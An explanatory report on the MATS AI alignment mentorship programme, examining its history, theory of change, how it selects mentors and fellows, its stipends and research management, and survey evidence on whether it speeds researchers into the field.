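# MATS and its case for training AI alignment researchers through mentorship

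## What is MATS, and why does it expect mentorship to produce researchers faster?

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to notice when a system is pursuing something else. The field is small, and many of its members fear that a highly capable system pursuing unintended goals would be catastrophic.

MATS, which originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, is a training programme for people who want to do AI alignment research. Its participants, now called fellows and formerly scholars, spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project. Each works under a mentor, an established researcher who chooses the fellow and supervises the work. MATS provides a stipend, housing, an office and computing power.

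### From a six-week trial to three cohorts a year

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, ran a six-week trial in late 2021 with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. SERI wanted the programme to help people move from finishing a reading group to working on alignment as a job. It recruited from an introductory reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and paid participants to study for ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, then each explained and extended one existing piece of alignment writing. Hubinger judged the results and decided who would go on to two months of original research. SERI limited the trial to "alignment theory", meaning reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments.

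The programme later lifted that restriction and grew. The second cohort, in summer 2022, had six mentors, and by October SERI (2022) was advertising 17 for the winter. By summer 2023 the programme had dropped SERI from its name. MATS Research is now a nonprofit with its own board, and it takes fellows in seven tracks, which include empirical and theoretical work, policy, systems security and biosecurity.

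MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the largest so far. MATS then added an autumn intake, bringing it to three cohorts a year. The Autumn 2026 cohort ran for 10 weeks in Berkeley and London and ended on 4 December. The next one lasts 12 weeks and starts on 19 January 2027.

The Residency, a separate scheme, takes its first people in early 2027. Each year it will offer up to 30 experienced researchers 6 to 24 months of work in Berkeley, London or Washington, DC, at an annual salary of $155,000 to $285,000 (MATS, 2026). One track is for people moving from neighbouring fields, another is for those who want a two-year staff post, and a third is for founders of new organisations or lines of research. Residents have no mentor but can consult advisors, whom MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes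 as "a resource, not a line of oversight". MATS evidently thinks that people who can already do research need time and an institution more than supervision, while its fellowship assumes that newcomers have different needs.

### The 2022 theory of change

A theory of change explains how an organisation expects its activities to lead to the result it wants. SERI (2022) published one with its call for the summer 2022 cohort, and MATS was still quoting it two years later. The theory is a list of beliefs. The only evidence SERI offered with it was a remark that the first cohort's shared office and housing had shown promising results.

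SERI started from the view that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on which questions matter or what would count as an answer. If so, relying on one research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods, would be reckless. SERI proposed to back many agendas in order to "decorrelate failure", so that a mistaken assumption in one would not undermine the rest. This argument supports inviting a wide range of mentors, but it does not yet explain why mentorship is preferable. It is also in tension with SERI's preference that fellows spend their first few months on their mentor's agenda rather than their own, which makes the early variety depend almost entirely on whom the organisers invite. SERI hoped that fellows would add to that variety later, once they could pursue original agendas and mentor others.

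MATS is based on the claim that working one-to-one with a mentor is the best and quickest way to learn alignment research, and that reading alone is worse for many people. Ryan Kidd, now MATS's co-executive director, has since argued that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship because some of the knowledge is "illegible", meaning that researchers have it but cannot easily write it down. He may have in mind things like knowing when to give up on an experiment.

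Fellows' own ratings partly support this. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, a report by MATS staff, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues found that 38% of that cohort named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the rest named their peers. But the fellows received all parts of the programme together, and no comparable group was given only a reading list, so the ratings can't show how much faster mentorship produces researchers.

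SERI thought mentor time was the limiting constraint, so it preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. The programme would lose one good fellow by rejecting a strong applicant, while a weak fellow would use up hours that a mentor could have spent on somebody better or on research. For the same reason, SERI built the programme around mentors' wishes. Mentors set their own selection questions, had wide say over how their part of the programme ran, and could leave whenever they liked.

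SERI also believed that many capable people stay out of the field because they have no contacts through whom to find a mentor, no peers to discuss research with, no financial security, or little appetite for risk. A programme can remove or reduce each of these obstacles. The evidence on money is mixed. Before Winter 2023-24, MATS asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would have taken part. The average was $2,160 a month, and 35% would have taken part without a stipend. MATS cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it fund about 18 more fellows. It is unknown how many people stayed away because the stipend was too low, since, as Rocket and colleagues point out, they never became alumni and so never answered the survey.

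Finally, MATS believed that fellows who shared housing and offices would generate new ideas together. Fellows ranked peers highly in the winter survey, which fits this belief, but they may value company for other reasons.

### Depth, breadth and taste

MATS later said that fellows should develop depth, breadth and taste. Depth means a thorough understanding of one specialist area and enough technical skill to do new work in it. Breadth means familiarity with the field's organisations and agendas, knowledge of useful results from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste, or research taste, is judgement about which questions to pursue, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to stop. MATS also counts the ability to weigh risks as part of taste, such as the chance that a safety project also advances capabilities research, which makes AI systems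 more powerful rather than safer. Kidd has described a similar scheme, the "T-model of research", which has epistemology in place of taste.

Fellows rate their own taste on a scale out of 10. A 1 means they need significant guidance on direction. A 5 means they can tell when they are stuck but may not find a better route, an 8 means they can usually find fruitful directions alone, and a 10 means they could lead a team. The case for apprenticeship is more believable for taste than for breadth, much of which a reading course can plausibly teach, because to develop taste a learner has to make choices and have someone experienced correct them.

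### A fellow's path through the programme

Early cohorts trained before starting their research. In summer 2022, fellows read and discussed one agenda for four weeks at about ten hours a week, then spent two weeks in a "research sprint" with a mentor to test the fit, and then moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. By Winter 2023-24, only Neel Nanda's fellows still trained first. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. His 30 trainees watched him do research live, attended lectures and reading groups, programmed in pairs and finished with a sprint, after which 10 continued. The other fellows joined weekly discussions of AI strategy during their research. More than half wanted fewer of these discussions, and MATS decided to make them opt-in.

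In the 2026 cohorts, fellows shape their project during the opening weeks. For example, those who join the group of mentors from the AI company Anthropic hear researchers pitch projects, get about a week to try some out, and start work on an assigned project in week two. From then on, a fellow can expect at least an hour a week with the mentor and messages in between. In Winter 2023-24, fellows reported a median of two hours of contact a week and an average of three. Midway through, fellows write a research plan in which they name the risk they are addressing, explain how their work would reduce it, and set out the steps. At the end, they present their results at a symposium.

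MATS also runs seminars by visiting researchers, mostly for breadth. It held 23 in summer 2023 and 12 the following winter, and fellows rated them 6.8 out of 10 on average. The median fellow thought they added a small part of the programme's value.

MATS funds selected fellows to continue their work after the main programme in an extension phase, which lasted four months in spring 2024 and now lasts 6 to 12. In MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension, nearly all the fellows felt that after ten weeks they had only just gained momentum and were far from publishable results. Mentors step back during the extension, and fellows work much more independently. MATS (2026) estimates that about 75% of fellows continue and that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS. "A few months of close mentorship" therefore describes the start of the experience better than the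 whole. If fellows do become productive sooner, the long, funded and lightly supervised extension may be part of the reason.

### Acceleration instead of outreach

MATS looks for people who already take AI risk seriously and tries to make them useful sooner, which Kidd calls an emphasis on "acceleration over conversion". Broad outreach, such as a university group or an introductory course, tries to persuade many people to take the risk seriously and accepts that few of them will become researchers. Kidd gives several reasons for MATS's emphasis: training a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, mentors are scarce, and MATS already turns away proficient researchers and engineers who have no better option.

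This is a good argument if mentors are the bottleneck, because each newly persuaded person then only lengthens the queue for mentorship. Otherwise, outreach has the advantage that it may add an entire career to the field, whereas accelerating someone who would have arrived anyway adds months. MATS also depends on other people's outreach for its applicants, and it conceded in a 2023 reply to critics of rapid growth that the field did not seem to be reaching senior researchers adequately.

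### How scarce is mentor time?

Rocket and colleagues asked the Winter 2023-24 mentors what they would have given up to take on one more fellow. Of these mentors, 95% said it would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have cut into time for their other fellows. It is unclear how much time their projects would have lost, since a mentor who would lose an hour a week and one who would lose a day both count towards the 95%.

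Most mentors that winter were willing to give up the research time to supervise more fellows, but they received fewer than they had asked for because MATS did not have the money to admit more. Funding had also capped the number of places the summer before, according to the same retrospective in which MATS described itself as "principally bottlenecked on mentor time". The 2022 premise therefore needs amending. Mentoring does take valuable research time, but money also helped to set the size of these two cohorts. The strict admissions policy still makes sense, because a weak fellow wastes a scarce place whether the shortage is of money or mentor time.

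SERI had hoped that fellows would partly make up for the demands of mentoring by working as research assistants. But in the winter survey, far fewer mentors said that MATS had advanced their own agenda than had expected it to. Rocket and colleagues put this down mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. Mentors did think they had become better at mentoring, by 18% on average. One estimated that the programme had brought forward their growth as a mentor by three to six months. If that is typical, MATS is slowly adding to the supply of mentorship, which it is short of.

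### Research management

MATS also tries to make better use of mentors' time through research management, in which MATS staff help fellows one-to-one with planning and obstacles, separately from the mentor's supervision. Before Winter 2023-24, this was optional coaching called Scholar Support. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week for a fellow. Fellows also hesitated to admit problems to their mentors, who would judge whether they could continue, so the coaches did not share what fellows told them with the mentors.

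The separation made common problems hard to spot, because coaches did not usually meet mentors and two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches. In autumn 2023 MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow of one mentor, Ethan Perez. The staff member asked about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the notes supplied almost all the value of his own check-ins, and MATS adopted the model. It is less confidential than the old one, although managers can still filter what they pass on. Holmes's *About my Job* (2025), a research manager's account of the extension phase in London, describes a half-hour weekly meeting with each fellow and about another hour of follow-up on drafts, applications and logistics, with anything sensitive removed from the notes that go to mentors.

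At the end of Winter 2023-24 MATS asked fellows and mentors what research management had been worth to them over the ten weeks.

| Self-reported benefit | Fellows, median | Fellows, mean | Mentors, median | Mentors, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive hours gained | 10 | 21 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Extra work accomplished | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Equivalent cash grant | $1,000 | $1,711 | $3,000 | $5,900 |

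The mean number of hours is about double the median in both groups, so a minority gained a lot and most gained modestly. At two hours of contact a week, a mentor spends 20 hours on each fellow over the programme. The median mentor's saving of four hours is a fifth of that.

The answers also don't fit together well. Rocket and colleagues treat the questions about hours and accomplishments as much the same, but the median fellow's ten hours is 2.5% of the 400 hours in ten 40-hour weeks, not 10%. Perhaps research managers helped fellows choose better work as well as do more of it, but it seems at least as likely that people are poor at estimating such things. The figures are good evidence that participants liked research management, but weak evidence of how much time it saved.

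### An invented example

A made-up example shows why MATS's organisers find the trade attractive. Suppose a mentor gives each of four fellows two hours a week for 12 weeks, a total of 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 hours, and each fellow starts productive work three months sooner as a result. Three months is about 12 weeks of 40 hours, or 480 hours, so the four fellows together gain about 1,920 hours, or 20 for every hour the mentor spends.

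The calculation treats an hour of a new researcher's work as equal to an hour of the mentor's, which few people would accept. The winter survey allows a rough correction. Among people who reported gaining hours from research management, the grant equivalents implied that mentors valued their time at $690 an hour and fellows at $160. At those rates, the mentor's 96 hours are worth about $66,000 and the fellows' 1,920 hours about $307,000. The return falls from 20 to 1 to under 5 to 1, which is still high. A mentor whose research was worth 20 times as much per hour as a fellow's would only break even.

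This also leaves out the time mentors spend reading applications and drafts outside meetings, and the 12 weeks each fellow gives up, which matter if the fellows would have spent them on useful research. It leaves out money too. For summer 2027, MATS lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing per fellow, or $172,800 for four, excluding housing, food and staff.

The three-month gain matters most, and it is purely an assumption. If the fellows would have found equally good mentors elsewhere, the gain is close to zero and the mentor's 96 hours achieved very little. But three months is far too low if some of them would never have entered the field.

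## How does MATS choose mentors and fellows, and does it choose well?

MATS chooses its mentors first and lets them choose the fellows. Its staff think mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Choosing mentors first also helps with fundraising, because funders look at the list of mentors before deciding how much to give.

### Choosing the mentors

For Winter 2023-24, prospective mentors filled in a form and MATS's executives reviewed it. Rocket and colleagues list six questions that guided them:

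- How much would extra support for this research agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
- What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
- How much would the field learn from trying the agenda, and could it open up a new approach if the current ones fail?
- How much experience does the person have of research and mentoring?
- What would they do with their time without MATS?
- How would backing them and their fellows shape the field's ideas and workforce?

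The fifth question counts against a researcher who already gets plenty of students through a university. The last one matters because MATS was training about 60 people a cohort when the whole field had roughly 500 technical researchers.

MATS could not fund all the fellows its mentors wanted, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most value. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new mentor got one, but the new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than the experienced mentor's eighth.

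These questions gave the staff a lot of influence over research they did not always know well. Kidd told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that for the second cohort he had picked mentors whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same offices, and that he later thought this an arbitrary way to steer a field. By Winter 2024-25, MATS was asking outside advisors. That winter, 87 people applied to be mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to admit 80 fellows. Twelve advisors scored the applicants out of 10, mostly within their own specialties. MATS accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors, and mentors pick fellows.

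Outsiders could not check the first link, because MATS initially kept the advisors' names secret so that they would be frank. After a reader objected, it published ten of the twelve names. Three of the ten, Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, have mentored for MATS, although MATS ignored any rating that advisors gave themselves. Kidd told Haimes that he modelled the panel on the experts whom Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, would consult. He said MATS does not ask the funder which mentors to choose, but a panel built this way is unlikely to catch the funder's mistakes.

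For a later summer cohort, 275 people applied to mentor and MATS rejected about 80% of them. It accepted the top tenth by advisors' scores and rejected the bottom 40%. Staff chose among the rest, based on former fellows' ratings of returning mentors and on which agendas staff thought needed more support. About half the accepted mentors came from this middle group.

### Choosing the fellows

In Winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants. Individual mentors accepted from 2.6% to 33% of theirs. Most mentors set their own application questions and tasks, and Nanda's task takes about ten hours. One applicant to the following cohort logged 31 hours of work on applications, with nine interviews in one week.

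The selection process is this demanding because mentor time is scarce and because MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few people. In a comment on its summer 2023 programme, MATS thought it plausible that the best one to five fellows would account for most of the cohort's impact. If that is right, accepting several solid fellows would not make up for overlooking one of the best.

MATS also doubts how much it can teach in ten weeks. In a May 2024 report, yams, Jones and colleagues, including Kidd, say that selecting people who are "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable than training a fast learner from scratch. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people rather than those it could improve most. The best applicants tend to have the best alternatives, which makes it harder to show that MATS changed their careers.

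To help mentors who run experiments, MATS paid the testing company CodeSignal to assess applicants' general programming. Of the accepted fellows, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of the applicants tested. But MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors read the applications before choosing who took one, so the 15% probably reflects applicants who already looked promising. Mentors did not treat the score as decisive. One mentor rejected two applicants with perfect or near-perfect scores, then wished that applicants had more programming experience.

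### The stipend

Strict filtering works only if the strongest people apply, and some of them may need to be paid. When MATS cut its pay from $40 an hour to fund more places, it chose $30 because that would have satisfied 85% of the alumni it surveyed. The average minimum was $21.79 an hour among those who wouldn't have come for free. Some of those who gave low figures had savings or a job to go back to, and some had taken the free housing and food into account.

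The survey had survivorship bias, and alumni also answered it knowing how useful the programme had been to them, which an applicant cannot know. Rocket and colleagues reply that both problems would remain at any stipend. That is true of a survey of alumni, but MATS could have asked people who had turned down an offer or abandoned an application. MATS did hear of one person whom the lower rate put off. The $19,200 stipend MATS lists for summer 2027 comes to $40 an hour over 12 forty-hour weeks, so MATS seems to have gone back to the old rate.

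### Can MATS tell who will do well?

For summer 2026, MATS centralised the early stages of selection. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened them and then scored the materials of those who passed. About 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. For applicants to empirical research, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

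MATS gave applicants lower marks for research skills when their experience was far from the mentor's subject. The technical execution score was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so ordinary software engineering made up only about a tenth of the overall score.

MATS (2026) analysed data from five cohorts to see how well its selection worked. When an applicant whom a mentor ranked was compared with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher formula score 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. This result is partly circular, because applicants with low scores never reached a mentor. Among those who did, the figure was 68%. Both figures measure how well the formula matches mentors' preferences, which can be wrong.

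How fellows perform after they arrive is a better test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares coding scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings of fellows. The table shows those results alongside the average ratings from MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The ratings cover skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to MATS's mission. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

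| Cohort | Mean rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or more | Accepted applicant has higher coding score than rejected one | Correlation of coding score with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% | not compared | not compared |
| Winter 2024-25 | 7.34 | 33% | 71% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% | 70% | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% | 78% | 0.02 |

Coding scores helped predict who got in, but not who did well. MATS took this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight.

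I doesn't follow that coding ability is useless to a fellow.

Every fellow in the comparison had already passed selection, and those admitted with low coding scores presumably had other strengths that compensated. For the same reason, height may predict little about performance among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal for becoming one. To find out how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some people without looking at their scores.

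The rest of the application predicts performance only a little better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that everything staff had recorded about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. It concluded that MATS can hope to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking applicants precisely within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

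This weakens the argument for such strict filtering, which is meant to find a handful of exceptional people. MATS's own data suggest that it cannot distinguish them from other good applicants. But the ratings are a crude measure. Mentors tended to score a fellow similarly on all four qualities, as if recording one general impression, and an impression after ten weeks may be a poor predictor of a fellow's career.

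### Has the bar risen or fallen?

In November 2025 Kidd argued online that the AI safety field undervalues people who found organisations. He thought the field could recruit widely because programmes such as MATS would keep standards high. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected rejected applicants to feel wronged and try to game the selection process, which would make good candidates harder to recognise.

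Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. Habryka thought it obvious that the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of the programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kidd called this incorrect and pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). He also said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had consistently improved.

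A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that the fellows are as good as before, because the rate depends on who applies. Suppose 90 people apply for 30 places and 20 of them are excellent. A few years later, 2,000 apply for 86 places and 40 are excellent. The acceptance rate has dropped from 33% to 4.3%. But even if the programme accepts every excellent applicant, their share of the places falls from 67% to 47%, and the median fellow is no longer excellent. Habryka also noted that his own theory predicts a falling rate, since it assumes that more and more people are trying to get in.

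Mentors' ratings would be better evidence, but they were flat over the three cohorts before Kidd wrote and improved only in the next one. MATS points out that keeping ratings steady while cohorts grow is an achievement. Habryka suspected that any rise came from recruiting more mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill, and asked to see how individual mentors' ratings had changed over time. Kidd largely agreed with this account of what mentors want, and thought it a good thing.

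Simon Lermen, a fellow in summer 2023 and again in summer 2025, guessed that the quality of fellows had gone down slightly. A few people in the 2023 cohort had impressed him greatly, and he saw less of that in 2025, but the 2023 cohort also had more very incompetent people. He found Habryka's charge "somewhat true" because he had met fellows who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though he said most were very concerned about it. This is one person's memory of two cohorts, but it is more specific than anything else in the exchange, and it does not support Habryka's "half".

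Lermen's account also fits another commenter's suggestion that early fellows were a little worse on average but varied more, so that more of them were outstanding. MATS believes that a few people produce most of the impact. If so, the number of exceptional fellows in each cohort matters more than the average or the median, and neither Kidd nor Habryka had figures for that number.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

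Kidd's explanation for what Habryka had noticed was that MATS had moved from theoretical towards empirical research, and so towards a different type of person. yams and colleagues had described three types after interviewing 31 people in the field:

- **Connectors** are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and use their own theories to decide which experiments matter. Evan Hubinger is one of the examples.
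- **Iterators** are strong experimentalists who test ideas quickly and learn from the results. The main example is Perez.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

In 2024, most organisations wanted iterators, and growing ones also needed amplifiers. Few wanted connectors without a strong record. Iterators are the easiest to select because selectors can look at their papers, code and test scores. Most interviewees thought that several experts would need to talk with a person over weeks to recognise a connector. A programme with thousands of applicants and busy mentors will therefore tend to pick iterators, even if it values both types equally.

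### A test of alignment knowledge

Lermen proposed that applicants answer basic questions without the internet or a language model. They might explain, for example, why a system could develop a drive for power when developers train it by rewarding success, or why humanity might get only one chance to align a system more capable than itself.

One commenter replied that this would have made sense when the field needed concepts, but that senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out. Alignment experiments have also become technically harder, and someone can build useful research tools without believing in existential risk. On this view, mentors know what their projects need, so MATS should let them decide.

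Others answered that senior researchers have always had more ideas than time, and that ideas likely to solve alignment are still scarce. They also worried that a fellow who doesn't understand or care about the risk may do good work for ten weeks and then take a job making AI more powerful. The commenter who had defended mentors' choices partly agreed. They conceded that mentors may simply choose whoever will finish the project, and that with so many applicants MATS could probably select for motivation without losing much skill. But they still thought Lermen's questions would be easy to game.

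That concession seems right. A mentor loses out if a project fails, but not if a fellow later works on something harmful, so MATS has a reason to set some requirements of its own.

MATS already does something similar. Its 2026 application asked people to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched MATS's own. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had taken part in barely predicted whether mentors would rank them. But an applicant can agree with MATS's order without being able to explain it, so this is a weaker test than the one Lermen wanted.

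### Does coding skill still matter?

AI systems are taking over much of the work that iterators do, a point Kidd raised in the exchange with Habryka. He thought mentors might again value strategic knowledge as AI replaces or supplements iterators. Connectors might also become more useful once AI agents can test their theories.

Employers seem to expect the same. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Some engineering skill keeps its value, though. Interviewees said senior engineers get more from AI tools because they notice bad code that junior engineers often accept.

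Anthropic has since acted on a similar view. In late 2026 it invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a paid residency of six weeks to six months. It said "the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning, and residents get time to learn it after they arrive.

AI can already do part of alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether the company's model Claude could develop, test and analyse its own alignment ideas. In another project, Anthropic had Claude agents propose and carry out training to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models. It considered the results an early sign that such training could soon become practical to automate. The researchers measured success with stand-ins for real-world behaviour,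 and did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Somebody still has to judge whether such measurements can be trusted, and a high score on a programming test is little evidence that an applicant can do that.

Giving the coding test less weight is therefore sensible, but MATS has no good replacement yet. Anthropic can look for judgement in the careers of senior people, whereas many MATS applicants have barely started theirs. MATS has tried a short test of research taste. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that this test was the most useful single addition to the 2026 score. It added about five percentage points to the chance of telling applicants whom mentors would rank from those they would not, but the margin of error just included no improvement.

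## How much does MATS speed people up?

MATS could speed people up in three ways. Someone already heading for alignment research might start sooner or do better work than they would have alone, and someone heading for a different career might switch to alignment. A switch is worth far more than an earlier start, so it matters which of these MATS causes. Measuring any of them requires knowing what the person would have done without MATS, which nobody can observe directly.

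### Where the first alumni went

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (preventing an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong). Another 29% were researching alignment independently.

Together that makes 78%, or about 56 people. But if 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. The true share depends on what those 85 were doing:

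- If none of them worked on alignment, the share is 56 ÷ 157, or about 36%.
- If all of them did, it is (56 + 85) ÷ 157, or about 90%.

Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%. If half of the missing alumni worked on alignment, the figure would be 63%.

In the same survey, 54% of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people. Only 8% thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% credited it with improving their research or technical skills and 38% with giving them credentials that employers recognise.

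### Publications and time saved

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written. These posts don't go through peer review, although some are substantial research.

MATS then asked what difference it had made, and 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, while 10% said MATS had brought it forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Another 8% said the publication was of much higher quality.

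The 78% figure is the most impressive but the least informative about speed. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a critical review of the evidence for such programmes, objects that MATS put "possibly" and "probably" into one category. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance that the paper would not exist without MATS can honestly answer "possibly". MATS also gives fellows a mentor and a new project, so it would be surprising if they had written the same paper anyway, but they might have written a different one.

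The answers about months saved are the most direct evidence on speed, but they come from very few people. The percentages can't be shares of all 72 respondents, because 78% of 72 is 56 people and only about 49 had published. If they are shares of those 49, about five people saved more than six months and about seven saved one to six months.

MATS may also have saved time for alumni who didn't say it sped them up. Someone who thinks their paper would never have existed without MATS has no later date to compare it with, and may have skipped the options about speed. Alumni could also choose several answers. One who had organised two conferences said the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by both less and more than six months. Because the answers overlap, nobody can use them to calculate the average number of months saved.

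A few alumni have estimated how much MATS sped them up. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Thomas Larsen estimates that he learned alignment more than three times as fast as he would have by studying a mathematical theory on his own. MATS chose this testimonial for its website, so it shows what the programme can do for someone who does well there rather than its usual effect.

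### What fellows would have done instead

At the start of Winter 2023-24, Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how they would most likely have spent the winter if MATS did not exist. The most common answers were:

- researching alignment without a mentor (24%)
- working at a technology company on something other than alignment (21%)
- researching alignment with a mentor (13%)
- taking classes (13%)

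So at least 37% expected to do alignment research anyway. MATS may have helped them do it better or faster, but it probably didn't bring them into the field. The gain could be much larger for those who would otherwise have been working at a technology company or taking classes. But the question covered only one winter. Someone who won a place at MATS might well have spent that winter at their old job and applied to another alignment programme in the spring.

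The summer 2023 cohort gave similar answers about what they might have done without MATS. Fellows could choose more than one option, and 50% chose independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a technology company. One would have worked remotely with the same mentor. Seventeen fellows answered an optional question comparing MATS with what they would have done instead. Nine thought they would have spent their time somewhat less usefully without MATS, and eight thought much less usefully.

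*Do AI safety talent programmes work* also notes that 30% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that determined might have found another way into the field, but being willing to work unpaid for a few months would not have got them a mentor.

### Better skills, and what mentors expected

Winter 2023-24 fellows rated their own skills out of 10 at the beginning and end of the programme. Their average rating rose by 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for technical depth, 1.35 for research taste, and 1.25 for the ability to explain how their research would reduce risk.

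This result is slightly awkward for MATS, because breadth improved more than taste, the skill apprenticeship should help most. But the differences are small, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on another. Some fellows also rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had realized how much they didn't know. If so, the averages understate what fellows learned.

In summer 2023 MATS asked fellows to compare their technical progress with what they would have expected from their summer otherwise. Their average rating was 7.2 on a scale from 1 (no improvement over that alternative) to 10 (significant improvement). This is a better question because it compares MATS with the alternative, but fellows still had to imagine how much progress they would have made without the program.

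Halfway through the winter programme, mentors assessed 56 fellows and judged that 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These are predictions, and mentors may have rated the fellows generously because they had chosen them.

Later publications by some of the same fellows offer a rough check. Of that cohort, 36 continued into the spring 2024 extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. About 75% had published a paper, a blog post or code. In one place, MATS says 57% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper, but in another it says 57% of those who had published did, which would be about 43% of the cohort. Even the higher figure is well below 77%, although it isn't limited to first-author papers or top conferences. Some papers may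 still have been under review.

The job predictions look less reliable. Most fellows in the extension wanted to join a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role unrelated to safety. Any fellows a lab hired straight after the winter would not have needed the extension, so this group may leave out the quickest successes.

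By December 2024, 11 of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. MATS gives two conflicting figures for the share with jobs at established safety organisations: 6% (one person) and about 17% (three people). MATS said it had partly failed to prepare people for life after the programme, and blamed the unemployment on a lack of backup plans, gaps in technical skill and a shortage of jobs.

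Faster training only starts a career sooner if someone is ready to pay for the work. For these fellows, the main delay came after MATS. They had learned to do research and most had published, but few had found a permanent job.

### Which part of MATS does the work?

If the speed-up comes from mentorship, fellows should value mentorship more than the rest of the programme. Whether they appear to depends on the survey question. In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% called mentorship either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers. In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. These results are compatible because a fellow might credit 60% of the value to a mentor and 30% to peers, and call both significant.

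Differences between mentors are more informative, because fellows in a cohort mostly share the same peers, office and housing. MATS found that the mentors who added least generally had very little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience, while those who added most had plenty of both. This is some of the best evidence that mentorship itself matters, but it isn't conclusive, because experienced mentors also attract more applicants and may end up with fellows who would have done well with any mentor.

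MATS also found in the summer 2023 answers that fellows who stopped seeing their publication record as an obstacle during the programme tended to credit more of the programme's value to their mentor, even after MATS accounted for how highly they rated that mentor. This may be because mentors are especially useful for getting a paper finished, or because fellows whose papers went well were more generous with credit.

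Peers can also do some of a mentor's job. One winter fellow with a hands-off mentor told Rocket and colleagues that another fellow and a research manager had given enough guidance instead. In the alumni survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, while 54% had met a mentor or adviser. Sara Price thought the spring 2024 extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her more time to explore and to work with people from other groups.

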